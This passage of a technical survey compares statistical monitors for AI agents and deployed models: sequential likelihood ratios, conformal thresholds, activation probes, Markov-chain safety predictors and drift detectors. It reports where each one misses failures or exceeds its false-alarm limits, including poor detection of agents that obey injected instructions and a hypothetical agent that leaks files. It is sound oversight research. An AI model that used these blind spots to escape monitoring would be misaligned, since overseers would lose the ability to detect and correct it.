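An error budget limits how often a monitor may raise a false alarm on a single run. The monitor must stay within that limit and still catch bad runs. Researchers have tested several designs on language models that solve maths problems, answer questions or use tools, and on simulated cars and household robots. They know how their test runs ended, so they can directly measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm and how often it misses a bad run.

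### From scores to evidence

The office monitor raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a threshold. E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, uses the whole sequence of scores. It estimates how much likelier the scores so far would be in a run that fails than in one that succeeds. The scores can come from any verifier, meaning a second model that rates each step. The method works as follows:

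1. Collect past runs, each with its scores and a label for the final result, and split them at random into two groups.
2. Use the first group to learn the likelihood ratio $M_t$ for each step $t$.
3. Use the second group to choose the value of $M_t$ that sets off the alarm.

If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probability densities of the scores in failed and successful runs, the ratio is

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)}.$$

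Nobody knows these densities, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. For each step, Sadhuka and colleagues train a logistic regression that takes the scores so far and returns a probability of success, $g_t$. If $\pi$ is the share of past runs that succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, and after three steps the classifier gives the current run a 30% chance of success. The ratio is then $(0.7/0.3)\times(0.6/0.4) = 3.5$, so these scores are 3.5 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

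### Two thresholds for the same ratio

If the densities are exact, $M_t$ can be read as a bettor's wealth, and Ville's inequality guarantees that raising an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$ keeps the false-alarm rate at most $\alpha$, however long the run lasts. Setting this threshold doesn't require a second group of runs.

The program sets the other threshold from the successful runs in the second group. It records the highest ratio each run reached, then picks a value that few of these peaks exceed. With 200 successful runs, and with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, it picks the fifth-highest peak. Only 2% of the peaks are above that value, which leaves a margin in case the 200 runs had unusually low peaks. The rule works for any quantity computed from the scores, so a badly estimated ratio makes the monitor less sensitive but doesn't break the limit on false alarms.

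A small example shows how much the choice matters in short runs. Suppose a verifier returns only "low" or "high" at each step, independently of earlier steps. "Low" has a probability of 60% in failing runs and 30% in successful ones. Each low score then doubles the ratio, and each high score multiplies it by 4/7. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the first rule needs a ratio of 20. Four low scores in a row give only 16, so in a run of up to four steps the alarm can't sound at all. In runs of exactly five steps, the two rules compare like this:

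| Alarm when the ratio reaches | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 37% |

Both thresholds respect the 5% limit. The higher one reserves most of its allowance for steps beyond the end of the run. But the lower threshold is safe only for runs of this length. If the agent started to take ten steps per run, an alarm at 8 would stop 6.2% of successful runs.

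### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, using two agents that call tools and one model that reasons step by step. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used five datasets of maths problems or questions and one of chess games between people. A revision in May 2026 replaced the chess games with competition maths. The runs were often short, averaging 2.4 steps on MedQA's medical questions and 4.7 on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several articles.

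The table gives results for HotpotQA. The first three rows come from the first version, with a false-alarm limit of 50%, and the others from the revision, with a limit of 40%.

| Monitor | Limit | False alarms | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator, threshold from past runs | 50% | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, threshold $1/\alpha$ | 50% | 21% | 62% |
| Recalibrated verifier | 50% | 61% | 84% |
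| E-valuator, threshold from past runs | 40% | 31% | 78% |
| E-valuator, $1/\alpha$ with a random last threshold | 40% | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier | 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Raw verifier, threshold from past runs | 40% | 12% | 36% |

These limits are too loose for an office agent in real use, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing methods. The $1/\alpha$ rule used less than half of its allowance, as expected with fewer than five steps per run. It missed 38% of the failures, twice as many as the rule based on past runs.

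The recalibrated verifier exceeded its false-alarm limit for a different reason. Its scores were adjusted probabilities of success, and it raised an alarm when a score fell below $\alpha$. Accurate probabilities don't bound the false-alarm rate, because that rate also depends on how common success is. In an extreme example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier correctly gives 9,900 runs a 0.5% chance of success and 100 runs a 50% chance, so about 50 runs would succeed in each group. An alarm on every run with a chance below 1% stops all 9,900 runs in the first group, including about half of all the runs that would have succeeded.

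In the revision, Sadhuka and colleagues also tested a less cautious version of the $1/\alpha$ rule, which multiplies the threshold at the last step by a random number between 0 and 1. This recovers some of the allowance that a short run leaves unused, and the false-alarm limit still holds if the ratios are exact. With estimated ratios, it failed on four of the six datasets. They think estimation error is the likely cause.

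*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) explains how such errors break the proof. A bettor's wealth has to average at most 1 on successful runs, but an estimated ratio can average more. If it averages 1.5 at some step, the chance of reaching 20 at that step can be as high as 7.5%. Training a separate classifier for each step can also break the proof, because the sequence of estimates might not behave like the wealth of one bettor, even if every estimate averaged exactly 1. Only the union bound would then apply, and over five steps it allows a false-alarm rate of up to 25% instead of 5%.

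Early alarms also save computation by stopping runs that will probably fail. On the MATH dataset, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, while the raw and recalibrated verifiers needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. The gain over skipping 16% of the problems at random is small, since that would also use 84% of the tokens and keep about 84% of the correct answers. The best result on any dataset was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

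### One threshold set by conformal risk control

Schirmer and colleagues asked whether a monitor needs the ratios at all. Their monitor compares every score with one fixed threshold $\lambda$, as the office monitor does, and they choose $\lambda$ by a method called conformal risk control. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of $n$ fine calibration runs that would set off an alarm at threshold $\lambda$, and let $\epsilon$ be the false-alarm limit. The method takes

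$$\hat\lambda = \max\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon\right\}.$$

The formula counts the new run as a false alarm in advance, so with 99 fine runs and a limit of 5%, it allows four of the 99 to set off an alarm. The threshold is the same as in the earlier office example, and the limit holds for the same reason if the runs are exchangeable.

As in that example, the limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs and scores that never tie, about 45% of calibration sets lead to a rate above 5%, and about 9% lead to a rate above 8%. Schirmer and colleagues' second procedure limits the rate for all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets by replacing the observed share with an upper confidence bound. This stricter guarantee makes the monitor less sensitive. For 99 runs, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both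 at 5%, the binomial rule that e-valuator uses would allow only one calibration run to set off an alarm instead of four.

The same formula can limit misses if the calibration runs are harmful ones and the company takes the lowest threshold that qualifies. Limiting the average miss rate to 5% requires at least 19 harmful runs, because $1/(n+1)$ alone exceeds 5% with fewer. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, ordinary use would supply 19 in about 190,000 runs. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, which became frequent in Schirmer and colleagues' tests on MATH when the miss limit was strict.

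These guarantees depend on what counts as one case. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a version for agents that treats a complete run as one case. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. *CORA* (2026) applies the formula to single actions of an agent that operates a phone. It executes an action only if the action's risk score is low enough, and it limits the probability that an action is both harmful and executed. If that limit is 1%, a harmful action could still be executed in up to 20% of 20-action runs. If only 0.5% of the actions an agent proposes are harmful, a monitor that blocks nothing satisfies the 1% limit.

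### How the simple threshold compares with e-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues monitored two models on MATH: Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A third model, trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning, supplied the scores. The two simple thresholds kept false alarms within their limits throughout, as did e-valuator with a threshold from past runs.

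E-valuator with the $1/\alpha$ threshold exceeded its limit in two settings, both on Mistral-7B, with limits of 5% and 10%. Schirmer and colleagues don't state a cause, but the most likely one is again error in the estimated ratios, since exact ratios would satisfy Ville's inequality. Mistral-7B's low success rate may have increased the error by leaving few successful runs to learn from. The threshold's caution in short runs, which looked excessive on HotpotQA, therefore can't be relied on to offset estimation error.

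The simple thresholds detected about as many wrong solutions as e-valuator with a threshold from past runs, but sooner, after about half the solution. They also detected harmful text sooner on two datasets. On FineHarm, a collection of single replies, they caught more harmful text than e-valuator. On a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, e-valuator with a threshold from past runs caught the most.

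These results seem to contradict those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who also tried a single threshold on raw scores. On HotpotQA, the threshold caught less than half as many failures as e-valuator, and it was slower on five of the six datasets. One probable reason is that the HotpotQA scores were coarse. The verifier was a general-purpose language model that wrote a probability after each step, and such models tend to repeat a few round numbers. When many runs share the lowest score, a threshold must stop all of them or none, which would explain why the single threshold produced 12% false alarms when it was allowed 40%. E-valuator can separate such runs because it combines several scores. A verifier trained to judge steps gives finer scores, so the ratio adds less.

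The speed comparison may also favour monitors that miss late failures, because Schirmer and colleagues' delay figures include only the bad runs that a monitor caught.

### Monitors that read a model's activations

Running a verifier after every step takes a lot of compute. A small classifier called a probe can produce scores with almost no extra compute, using the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one.

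A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose it scores 8% of good runs as more suspicious than every bad run, and the other 92% as less suspicious than every bad run. Its AUROC is 0.92. But if at most 5% of good runs may trigger an alarm, the threshold has to fall among the scores of that 8%, so the monitor catches no bad runs.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* looked for this gap in four settings. It set each threshold on separate calibration data so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate would stay within the limit. The monitors in the table combine a probe with features of the visible text.

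| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | Actual false alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| Whether a web agent will fail | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

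The study set a target of 80% detection at both limits, but no monitor reached it. Monitors that used activations did better than text-only monitors in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, detection rose from 38% to 64% for high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% for refusals.

The third setting used AgentDojo, a test in which an agent reads a tool result that contains a malicious instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times, and the false-alarm limit applied to all ten attempts together. This is much stricter than a limit per attempt, because each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. A different probe, with an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. At the 5% limit, the combined monitor caught 14% of the bad cases when a case was a single attempt, and 3% when it was all ten.

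The AgentDojo monitors also exceeded their 10% limit on false alarms, with rates of 19% to 20%. The main probe raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%, so chance is a poor explanation for the excess.

In the fourth setting, the calibration data contained only 23 independent good cases, and even the 10% limit needs 29 for 95% confidence. The program therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. Its false-alarm rate was zero, but the study rightly doesn't count that as a success.

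Training a probe for the range of false-alarm rates a company can accept may work better than training it for AUROC. In an exploratory test on refusals, this lowered AUROC from 0.93 to 0.92 but raised detection at a 10% false-alarm limit from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach at the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so it isn't dependable yet.

### Monitors that predict violations

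The monitors so far evaluate a run by its scores. Another kind predicts where a run is likely to lead from how past runs moved between situations. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) describe each situation by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. They count how often past runs moved from each combination of answers to each other one, and use the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe to the end, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold $\theta$.

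Suppose the office agent either has a confidential file open or doesn't. With a file open, it closes the file at the next step with probability 70%, keeps it open with probability 20% and emails it to an outsider with probability 10%. With no file open, it finishes the run with probability 50%, opens a file with probability 30% and carries on with probability 20%. If $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the probabilities of a safe end with and without an open file, then

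$$h_1 = 0.7\,h_0 + 0.2\,h_1 \quad\text{and}\quad h_0 = 0.5 + 0.3\,h_1 + 0.2\,h_0 .$$

The solution is $h_1 \approx 0.81$ and $h_0 \approx 0.93$. With $\theta = 0.9$, the monitor intervenes when the agent opens a file, before any leak. With $\theta = 0.95$, it intervenes at the start of every run, and with $\theta = 0.8$, it never warns. A chain with few situations has few possible probabilities, so a small change in the threshold can completely change the monitor's behaviour.

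The driving experiments showed similar jumps. Wang and colleagues tested the monitor in a driving simulator on seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and it gave a warning before every one. The warning times depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold $\theta$ | Shortest and longest average warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
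| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning time came from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At the setting without false alarms, the monitor warned less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. In one of them, it warned 0.01 seconds ahead, although each calculation takes about 0.1 seconds.

For household tasks, Wang and colleagues used a simulated robot controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the model's prompt.

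| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Fall in unsafe runs | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

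The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by 82%. Warning the model was a much better tradeoff, since it could often change its plan and still finish. However, more than a third of the unsafe runs still occurred with warnings, so they would be a poor choice where one violation is disastrous.

A theorem guarantees that, with enough past runs, the learned chain's estimate of the probability of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true value, at a chosen confidence. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs. The driving scenarios need between 185 and 1,016 for a weaker version of the guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the theorem doesn't cover the monitors they tested. Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 is large for a threshold of 0.9. The theorem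 also assumes that the yes-or-no questions capture everything relevant. If the office agent becomes more likely to leak a file the third time it opens one, a chain that doesn't count openings will give the wrong probability however many runs it learns from.

In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes to keep learning such a model while the agent works, instead of relying on old runs. The model also separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. Koohestani built a working version for an agent that repairs software but reports no false-alarm or miss rates, so the experiment shows only that the approach is feasible.

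### The calibration runs and the score

The successful tests of e-valuator all met its main assumption, that calibration and test runs are exchangeable, because Sadhuka and colleagues split each dataset into the two groups at random, repeating the split 50 times. The results show that the rule and the program work when the assumption holds, but not how the monitor would handle a kind of task that was absent from the calibration runs.

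*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used different AgentDojo user tasks for calibration and testing, and false alarms rose to nearly twice the limit. At the 5% limit, a monitor that read only the visible text raised false alarms in 2.7% of all good cases, but in 14% of those involving the messaging service Slack. For the office agent, a threshold set on travel bookings may fail on payroll even if the agent doesn't change. Slower changes from one run to the next cause further problems that a monitor of single runs can't detect.

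A few hundred calibration runs were enough in Sadhuka and colleagues' tests. With only 100 labelled runs on MATH, the false-alarm and detection rates varied more between splits. Sadhuka and colleagues divide a 5% limit into 4.5% for $\alpha$ and 0.5% for $\delta$, which requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold, plus the runs used to learn the ratios.

Calibration controls the error rate, but detection depends on how well the score separates good runs from bad ones. Schirmer and colleagues showed this by changing only the score. On Mistral-7B's maths solutions, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the trained verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. The same monitors caught about half when they used the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra compute. The harmful-text tests showed a similar difference. A verifier trained on FineHarm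 caught nearly all the harmful replies in that dataset, while a general safety classifier caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations.

More calibration data can't make up for a weak score. In the refusal test, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* later used more of its fixed supply of data for calibration, but detection still fell short of the target.

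## Experiments on monitors that watch a whole deployment

A monitor that watches single runs starts over with each task, so it can't detect whether the office agent fails more often in June than it did in January. To find out, the company has to pool evidence from many runs and compare it with the evidence it used to approve the agent. Several research groups have built monitors that do this, and have tested them mostly on data streams in which the researchers introduced the change themselves, so they knew when it began.

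### The error rate now and at approval

Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced supervised risk monitoring in 2022. "Risk" here means expected loss, which for right-or-wrong outcomes is the error rate. Let $R_0$ be the agent's true error rate under the conditions in which the company approved it, and let $\bar R_t$ be the running risk, the average of its true error rates over the first $t$ steps of deployment. The company chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and wants an alarm if $\bar R_t$ ever exceeds $R_0 + \varepsilon$. It knows neither quantity, so the monitor uses two bounds:

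- $U_0$ is an upper bound on $R_0$. The company calculates it once, from labelled runs collected before deployment, and it is too low with probability at most $\delta_S$.
- $L_t$ is a lower bound on $\bar R_t$, which the monitor updates as new labels arrive. It comes from a confidence sequence, so the probability that it is ever too high, at any step, is at most $\delta_T$.

The alarm sounds when $L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$. If the agent is within the tolerance and both bounds are correct, then at every step

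$$L_t \le \bar R_t \le R_0 + \varepsilon \le U_0 + \varepsilon,$$

and the alarm stays silent. A false alarm therefore requires at least one wrong bound. By the union bound, its probability is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, even if the two errors are related.

Suppose staff labelled 1,000 runs before approval and found 50 failures, and the company allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, split into 1% for the baseline and 4% for the running risk. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(100)/2000}$, or 4.8 percentage points, so the baseline bound $U_0$ is 9.8%. An exact binomial bound lowers it to about 6.8%. With that bound and a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the running risk passes 8.8%. If the agent's true error rate was 5% and rises to 8%, the alarm will probably never sound, although the 3-point rise exceeds the tolerance. Later data can't correct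 this, because the baseline bound depends only on runs from before deployment.

### Many machine labels and a few true ones

The method needs true labels throughout the deployment, and staff can label only a small share of runs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add cheap labels from a second model, which may be unreliable. At each step, their method works as follows:

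1. The second model labels a large batch of runs, which gives a machine estimate of the error rate.
2. Staff label a few other runs from the same step, and the second model labels these too.
3. The monitor measures how far the machine's error rate differs from the staff's on the runs that both labelled, and corrects the machine estimate by this difference.

Suppose the machine flags failures in 12% of 1,500 runs. Staff label another 100 runs and find 6 failures, while the machine flags 13 of them. The machine overstates the rate by 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5%.

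In symbols, let $\tilde m_N$ be the machine's error rate on the large batch, $\tilde m_n$ its error rate on the runs that staff also labelled, and $m_n$ the staff's error rate on those runs. With a weight $\eta \ge 0$ that says how much to rely on the machine, the estimate is

$$\hat R_t = \eta\,\tilde m_N + (m_n - \eta\,\tilde m_n).$$

Both sets are random samples of the same step's runs, so $\tilde m_N$ and $\tilde m_n$ have the same expected value and cancel on average. That leaves the expected value of $m_n$, which is the true error rate. This holds however bad the machine's labels are. In the example, a machine that labels every run a failure gives $100\% + 6\% - 100\% = 6\%$, which is the staff's figure.

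A poor labeller can still make the estimate noisier. Suppose 5% of runs fail, and each step has one staff label and 15 machine labels. If the machine flags 80% of failures and 2% of good runs, the best weight for its labels is about 0.63, which roughly halves the variance of the estimate. If the machine labels runs as failures at random half the time and the monitor gives those labels full weight, the variance is more than six times as large as without the machine labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the best weight from the previous 60 steps. The weight must not depend on the current step's data, for the same reason that a bettor must choose a stake before seeing the outcome.

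Even with a good labeller, the alarm may not come sooner. Each step's estimate can now lie anywhere between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, and the confidence sequence has to allow for this. Zhang and colleagues show that the machine labels help only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for the wider range.

The guarantee is called assumption-free because it places no restriction on how the data change from step to step or on the machine labeller's quality. However, staff must choose the runs they label at random within each step. If they label only the runs that the office monitor flagged, the machine labeller's errors on those runs may differ from its errors on the rest, and the correction then fails.

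### A language model that meets harder questions

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from five public collections, including medical exams and common-sense puzzles. The judge, a second language model, answered the same questions, and the monitor counted an error whenever the two answers differed. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 machine labels. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions, selected because a larger model got them wrong.

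The running risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor with machine labels raised its alarm at around step 500 on average, and the supervised version, which used only the true labels, at around step 530. A better judge made a larger difference:

| Judge | Average alarm, full weight on the judge | Average alarm, weight learned from past data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
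| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the best judge, the delay after step 280 was about 170 steps instead of 250. With the weakest judge at full weight, the machine labels barely shortened the delay. In repeated trials without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target of 15% throughout.

That target is loose for a monitor whose alarms might stop a service. The experiments' defaults were looser still, allowing 5% for the baseline and 20% for the running risk. For a system that is already bad at launch, Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula in which the delay is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta_T)$. By that formula, cutting the running-risk allowance from 20% to 4% would double the delay, unless the company also adjusted the bets behind the bound.

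A test on gradually corrupted images gave similar results. The running risk passed its limit at step 600, and the alarm came at around step 760 with machine labels and 800 without them. A monitor that had no true labels during deployment raised no alarm in the period studied. Such monitors also depend on assumptions about how well their substitute for the true loss works, which a company would find hard to check without labels.

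### Late changes and the running average

Eighty of the steps in the language-model test passed before there was anything for the monitor to detect, because the first 200 steps of easier questions kept the average down. Suppose the error rate jumps by $D$ after $c$ good steps. The running risk exceeds the tolerance only after a further

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{D-\varepsilon}$$

steps, so this part of the delay is proportional to the length of the good record. If the harder questions had caused a single jump of the same size after 2,000 steps instead of 200, the running risk would have taken 800 steps to pass the limit instead of 80. Any wait for statistical evidence comes on top of that.

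Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their hypothesis is that the expected loss at every step, given everything seen before, is at most a fixed limit. If $z_t$ is the loss at step $t$ and $r$ is the limit, the bettor's wealth changes by the factor

$$1 + \lambda_t\,(z_t - r),$$

as in the alarm on audited verdicts. The hypothesis makes no reference to a baseline, so the company doesn't have to estimate one, and the losses don't have to be independent. The bettor sets the stake $\lambda_t$ from the average and variance of past losses, and stakes nothing while that average is below the limit. A long good period therefore needn't cost much wealth.

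With a limit of 10% and a threshold of $10, their rule for the stake would take about 200 labelled runs to detect an error rate of 15%, and about 22 to detect one of 30%. These figures assume that the bettor has already learned the new rate. A bettor that averages over the whole history learns it more slowly after a long good record, so Timans and colleagues use a window of recent losses. They warn that a short window makes false alarms more likely. The guarantee still holds if the window only sets the stake. But a monitor that also dropped old gains and losses from the wealth would in effect start a new test at every step, and Ville's inequality wouldn't limit the chance of a false alarm across all these tests.

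In one experiment, an image classifier had to flag photographs unlike those in its training set, and the researchers raised the share of such photographs in steps. They set both the risk limit and the false-alarm limit to 10% and repeated the experiment 50 times. A plain rule that raised an alarm when the observed average loss passed 10% followed the true risk closely but gave false alarms. The betting monitors kept their false-alarm guarantee but reacted more slowly. The fastest betting monitor was the one that multiplied its wealth at each step.

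Timans and colleagues monitored many settings of the classifier at once and removed each setting when its test raised an alarm. The guarantee holds for each setting separately, so a company that looks at the remaining settings and picks one has no guarantee for that choice unless it corrects for the number of settings.

Testing the current risk isn't always better than testing a running average. If the office agent makes more errors for one week while a supplier changes its invoices, a test of the current risk may trigger an unnecessary retraining. A test of the running average probably wouldn't raise an alarm that week, but it would also miss a week in which the agent leaked files. The choice therefore depends on whether a short lapse can do serious harm.

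### Changes that may be harmless

Error rates also change when the work changes. Suppose payroll tasks produce larger errors than travel bookings, and the company starts giving the agent more payroll work. A test of exchangeability will eventually raise an alarm, even if the agent handles each kind of task as well as before.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adapts to mild changes of this kind. For each new case, the monitor calculates the share of past cases with a larger error score. If the data are exchangeable and the monitor breaks ties at random, these shares are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and a bettor can't expect to profit from predicting them. If errors grow, small shares become common and the bettor gains. The monitor also gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current work.

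Suppose the office has 100 past runs, 80 travel bookings and 20 payroll tasks, and the two kinds are now equally common. Each past travel run gets a weight of 0.625 and each past payroll run a weight of 2.5. If 4 of the travel runs and 12 of the payroll runs had larger errors than the new run, the share of past runs with larger errors is 16% unweighted and 32.5% weighted, so the new run looks less unusual with weighting.

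A second bettor watches only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts to adjust the weights. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. The company can use this distinction to decide what to repair.

On medical-expenditure data with a harmful change in that relation, WATCH took an average of 115.8 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 536.6 for a betting version of supervised risk monitoring. Both had a false-alarm limit of 1%, and the averages are over 200 repetitions. The same monitor without weights took 114.8 cases, so the weights didn't account for the speed. In another test on the same data, where the inputs changed harmlessly, the weights let WATCH avoid the unnecessary alarms that the unweighted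 monitor raised.

The large difference in speed also depends on the kind of guarantee. When Prinster and colleagues instead required an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms, the delays were 102 cases for WATCH and 111 for risk monitoring. On bicycle-rental data, the delays were practically equal. WATCH reacts to any change in the pattern of errors that its weights don't explain, while risk monitoring raises an alarm only when the error rate is too high.

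The first four versions of the WATCH paper omitted an assumption that its proof needs, and Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem allows each new case to depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. The experiments aren't affected, because the hypothesis they test satisfies this condition. An office agent that keeps notes between errands might violate it, since booking a trip and then filing the receipts can leave the agent in a different state from doing the same tasks in reverse.

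### Changes in calibration

An agent can also become overconfident while its accuracy stays the same. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which tests whether the relation between a model's forecasts and the outcomes has changed. Suppose the office agent forecasts how many days a refund will take and gives a 70% chance that it will arrive within nine days. If the refund takes exactly nine days, the monitor records 0.7. For a calibrated model, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor requires only that the values are independent and keep the same distribution, even if they are spread unevenly, so it tolerates a model that has always been miscalibrated in the same way.

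Farran ran 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 samples before a change and 2,500 after it, and set the false-alarm limit to 5%. PITMonitor raised an alarm before the change in 3.8% of streams and after it in the other 96.2%. The average delay depended on the kind of change:

| Change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, for all inputs | 77 samples | 27 samples |
| Gradual, for all inputs | 189 samples | 27 samples |
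| Local at first, then spreading | 1,919 samples | 115 samples |

ADWIN, an older detector that compares averages over windows of varying length, was faster in every case and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. It was the better detector over this horizon, but its guarantee covers each window separately, not the whole stream, so the 0.9% is weak evidence of how often it would raise false alarms in a much longer deployment. It also monitored the size of the forecast errors, which may not reveal a change that affects only confidence.

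PITMonitor has its own difficulty detecting late changes. It divides the initial dollar among bettors who start at different times, and later bettors get much less. A bettor who starts at sample 2,500 would have to multiply its share by about 125 million to set off the alarm alone. The monitor also ranks each new value against earlier ones, including those recorded since the change, so after a while the changed values no longer look unusual. Farran suggests periodically resetting the histogram that guides the bets. This doesn't affect the false-alarm limit, because the limit holds for any bets chosen from past data.

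PITMonitor reacts to any change in calibration, including an improvement, so after an alarm staff have to inspect the recorded values to find out whether calibration got better or worse.

### Models known only within ranges

Some monitors compare an agent with a model of its behaviour, such as the office agent's Markov chain. A company that estimates the chain's probabilities from past runs will get them slightly wrong, so a monitor that tests these exact estimates will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. Kurečka and colleagues therefore specify a range for each probability in the model, and their monitor bets only on terms that are fair, or worse than fair, for every value in the range.

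Suppose that, under the model, the agent closes a confidential file at the next step with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bettor who suspects that the true figure is 45% can buy a $1 ticket that pays about 69 cents if the agent closes the file and $1.57 if it doesn't. The ticket pays $1 on average if the true probability is 65%, and less if it is higher. If the bettor is right, their wealth reaches $20 after about 36 such steps.

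A monitor usually has no advance information about how the model is wrong, and Kurečka and colleagues show how much the time to an alarm depends on the information it uses. In one example, an agent moves along a line of 13 cells, and an unmodelled wind pushes it to the right. The agent tries to move left 90% of the time. A monitor given the wind's strength would raise an alarm after about 130 steps. One that learns separate probabilities for each cell takes about 2,100 steps, because it has to learn the effect of the same wind again in every cell. One that uses only the model's predicted probabilities for the outcomes takes about 1,200, and one that also uses the agent's position takes about 350.

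The second of these monitors can fail to detect the wind. The agent's intended moves succeed 55% of the time in one direction and 95% in the other. If it tries to move left and right equally often, the average is 75%, as the model predicts. For the same reason, an office agent could become worse at payroll and better at travel without any change in its overall error rate.

Kurečka and colleagues designed a monitor that splits the initial dollar among 300 betting strategies, each of which weights the available information differently. They compared it with other monitors in 925 cases from 23 simulated environments, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps in each case and a false-alarm limit of 5%. In all 148 cases where the model was correct, the false-alarm rate stayed below the limit. Where the model was wrong, their monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor given the true probabilities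 raised an alarm, compared with 15.8% for a monitor that scores the model's predictions and 21.5% for one that learns each probability separately.

The monitors in this section need different data, and their alarms mean different things:

| Monitor | An alarm is evidence that | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | the average error rate since launch has risen beyond the tolerance | true labels for a few randomly chosen runs at each step |
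| Timans and colleagues | the risk exceeded a fixed limit at some step | a true label for every loss it bets on |
| Prinster and colleagues | correct answers relate differently to inputs, or the weights don't fit the new inputs | true outcomes, and independent cases before and after the input change |
| Farran | calibration has changed in either direction | true outcomes, and independent values with one fixed distribution until the change |
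| Kurečka and colleagues | the system's behaviour has left the model's ranges | a model whose ranges were right to begin with, but no labels |

### An alarm that triggers an intervention

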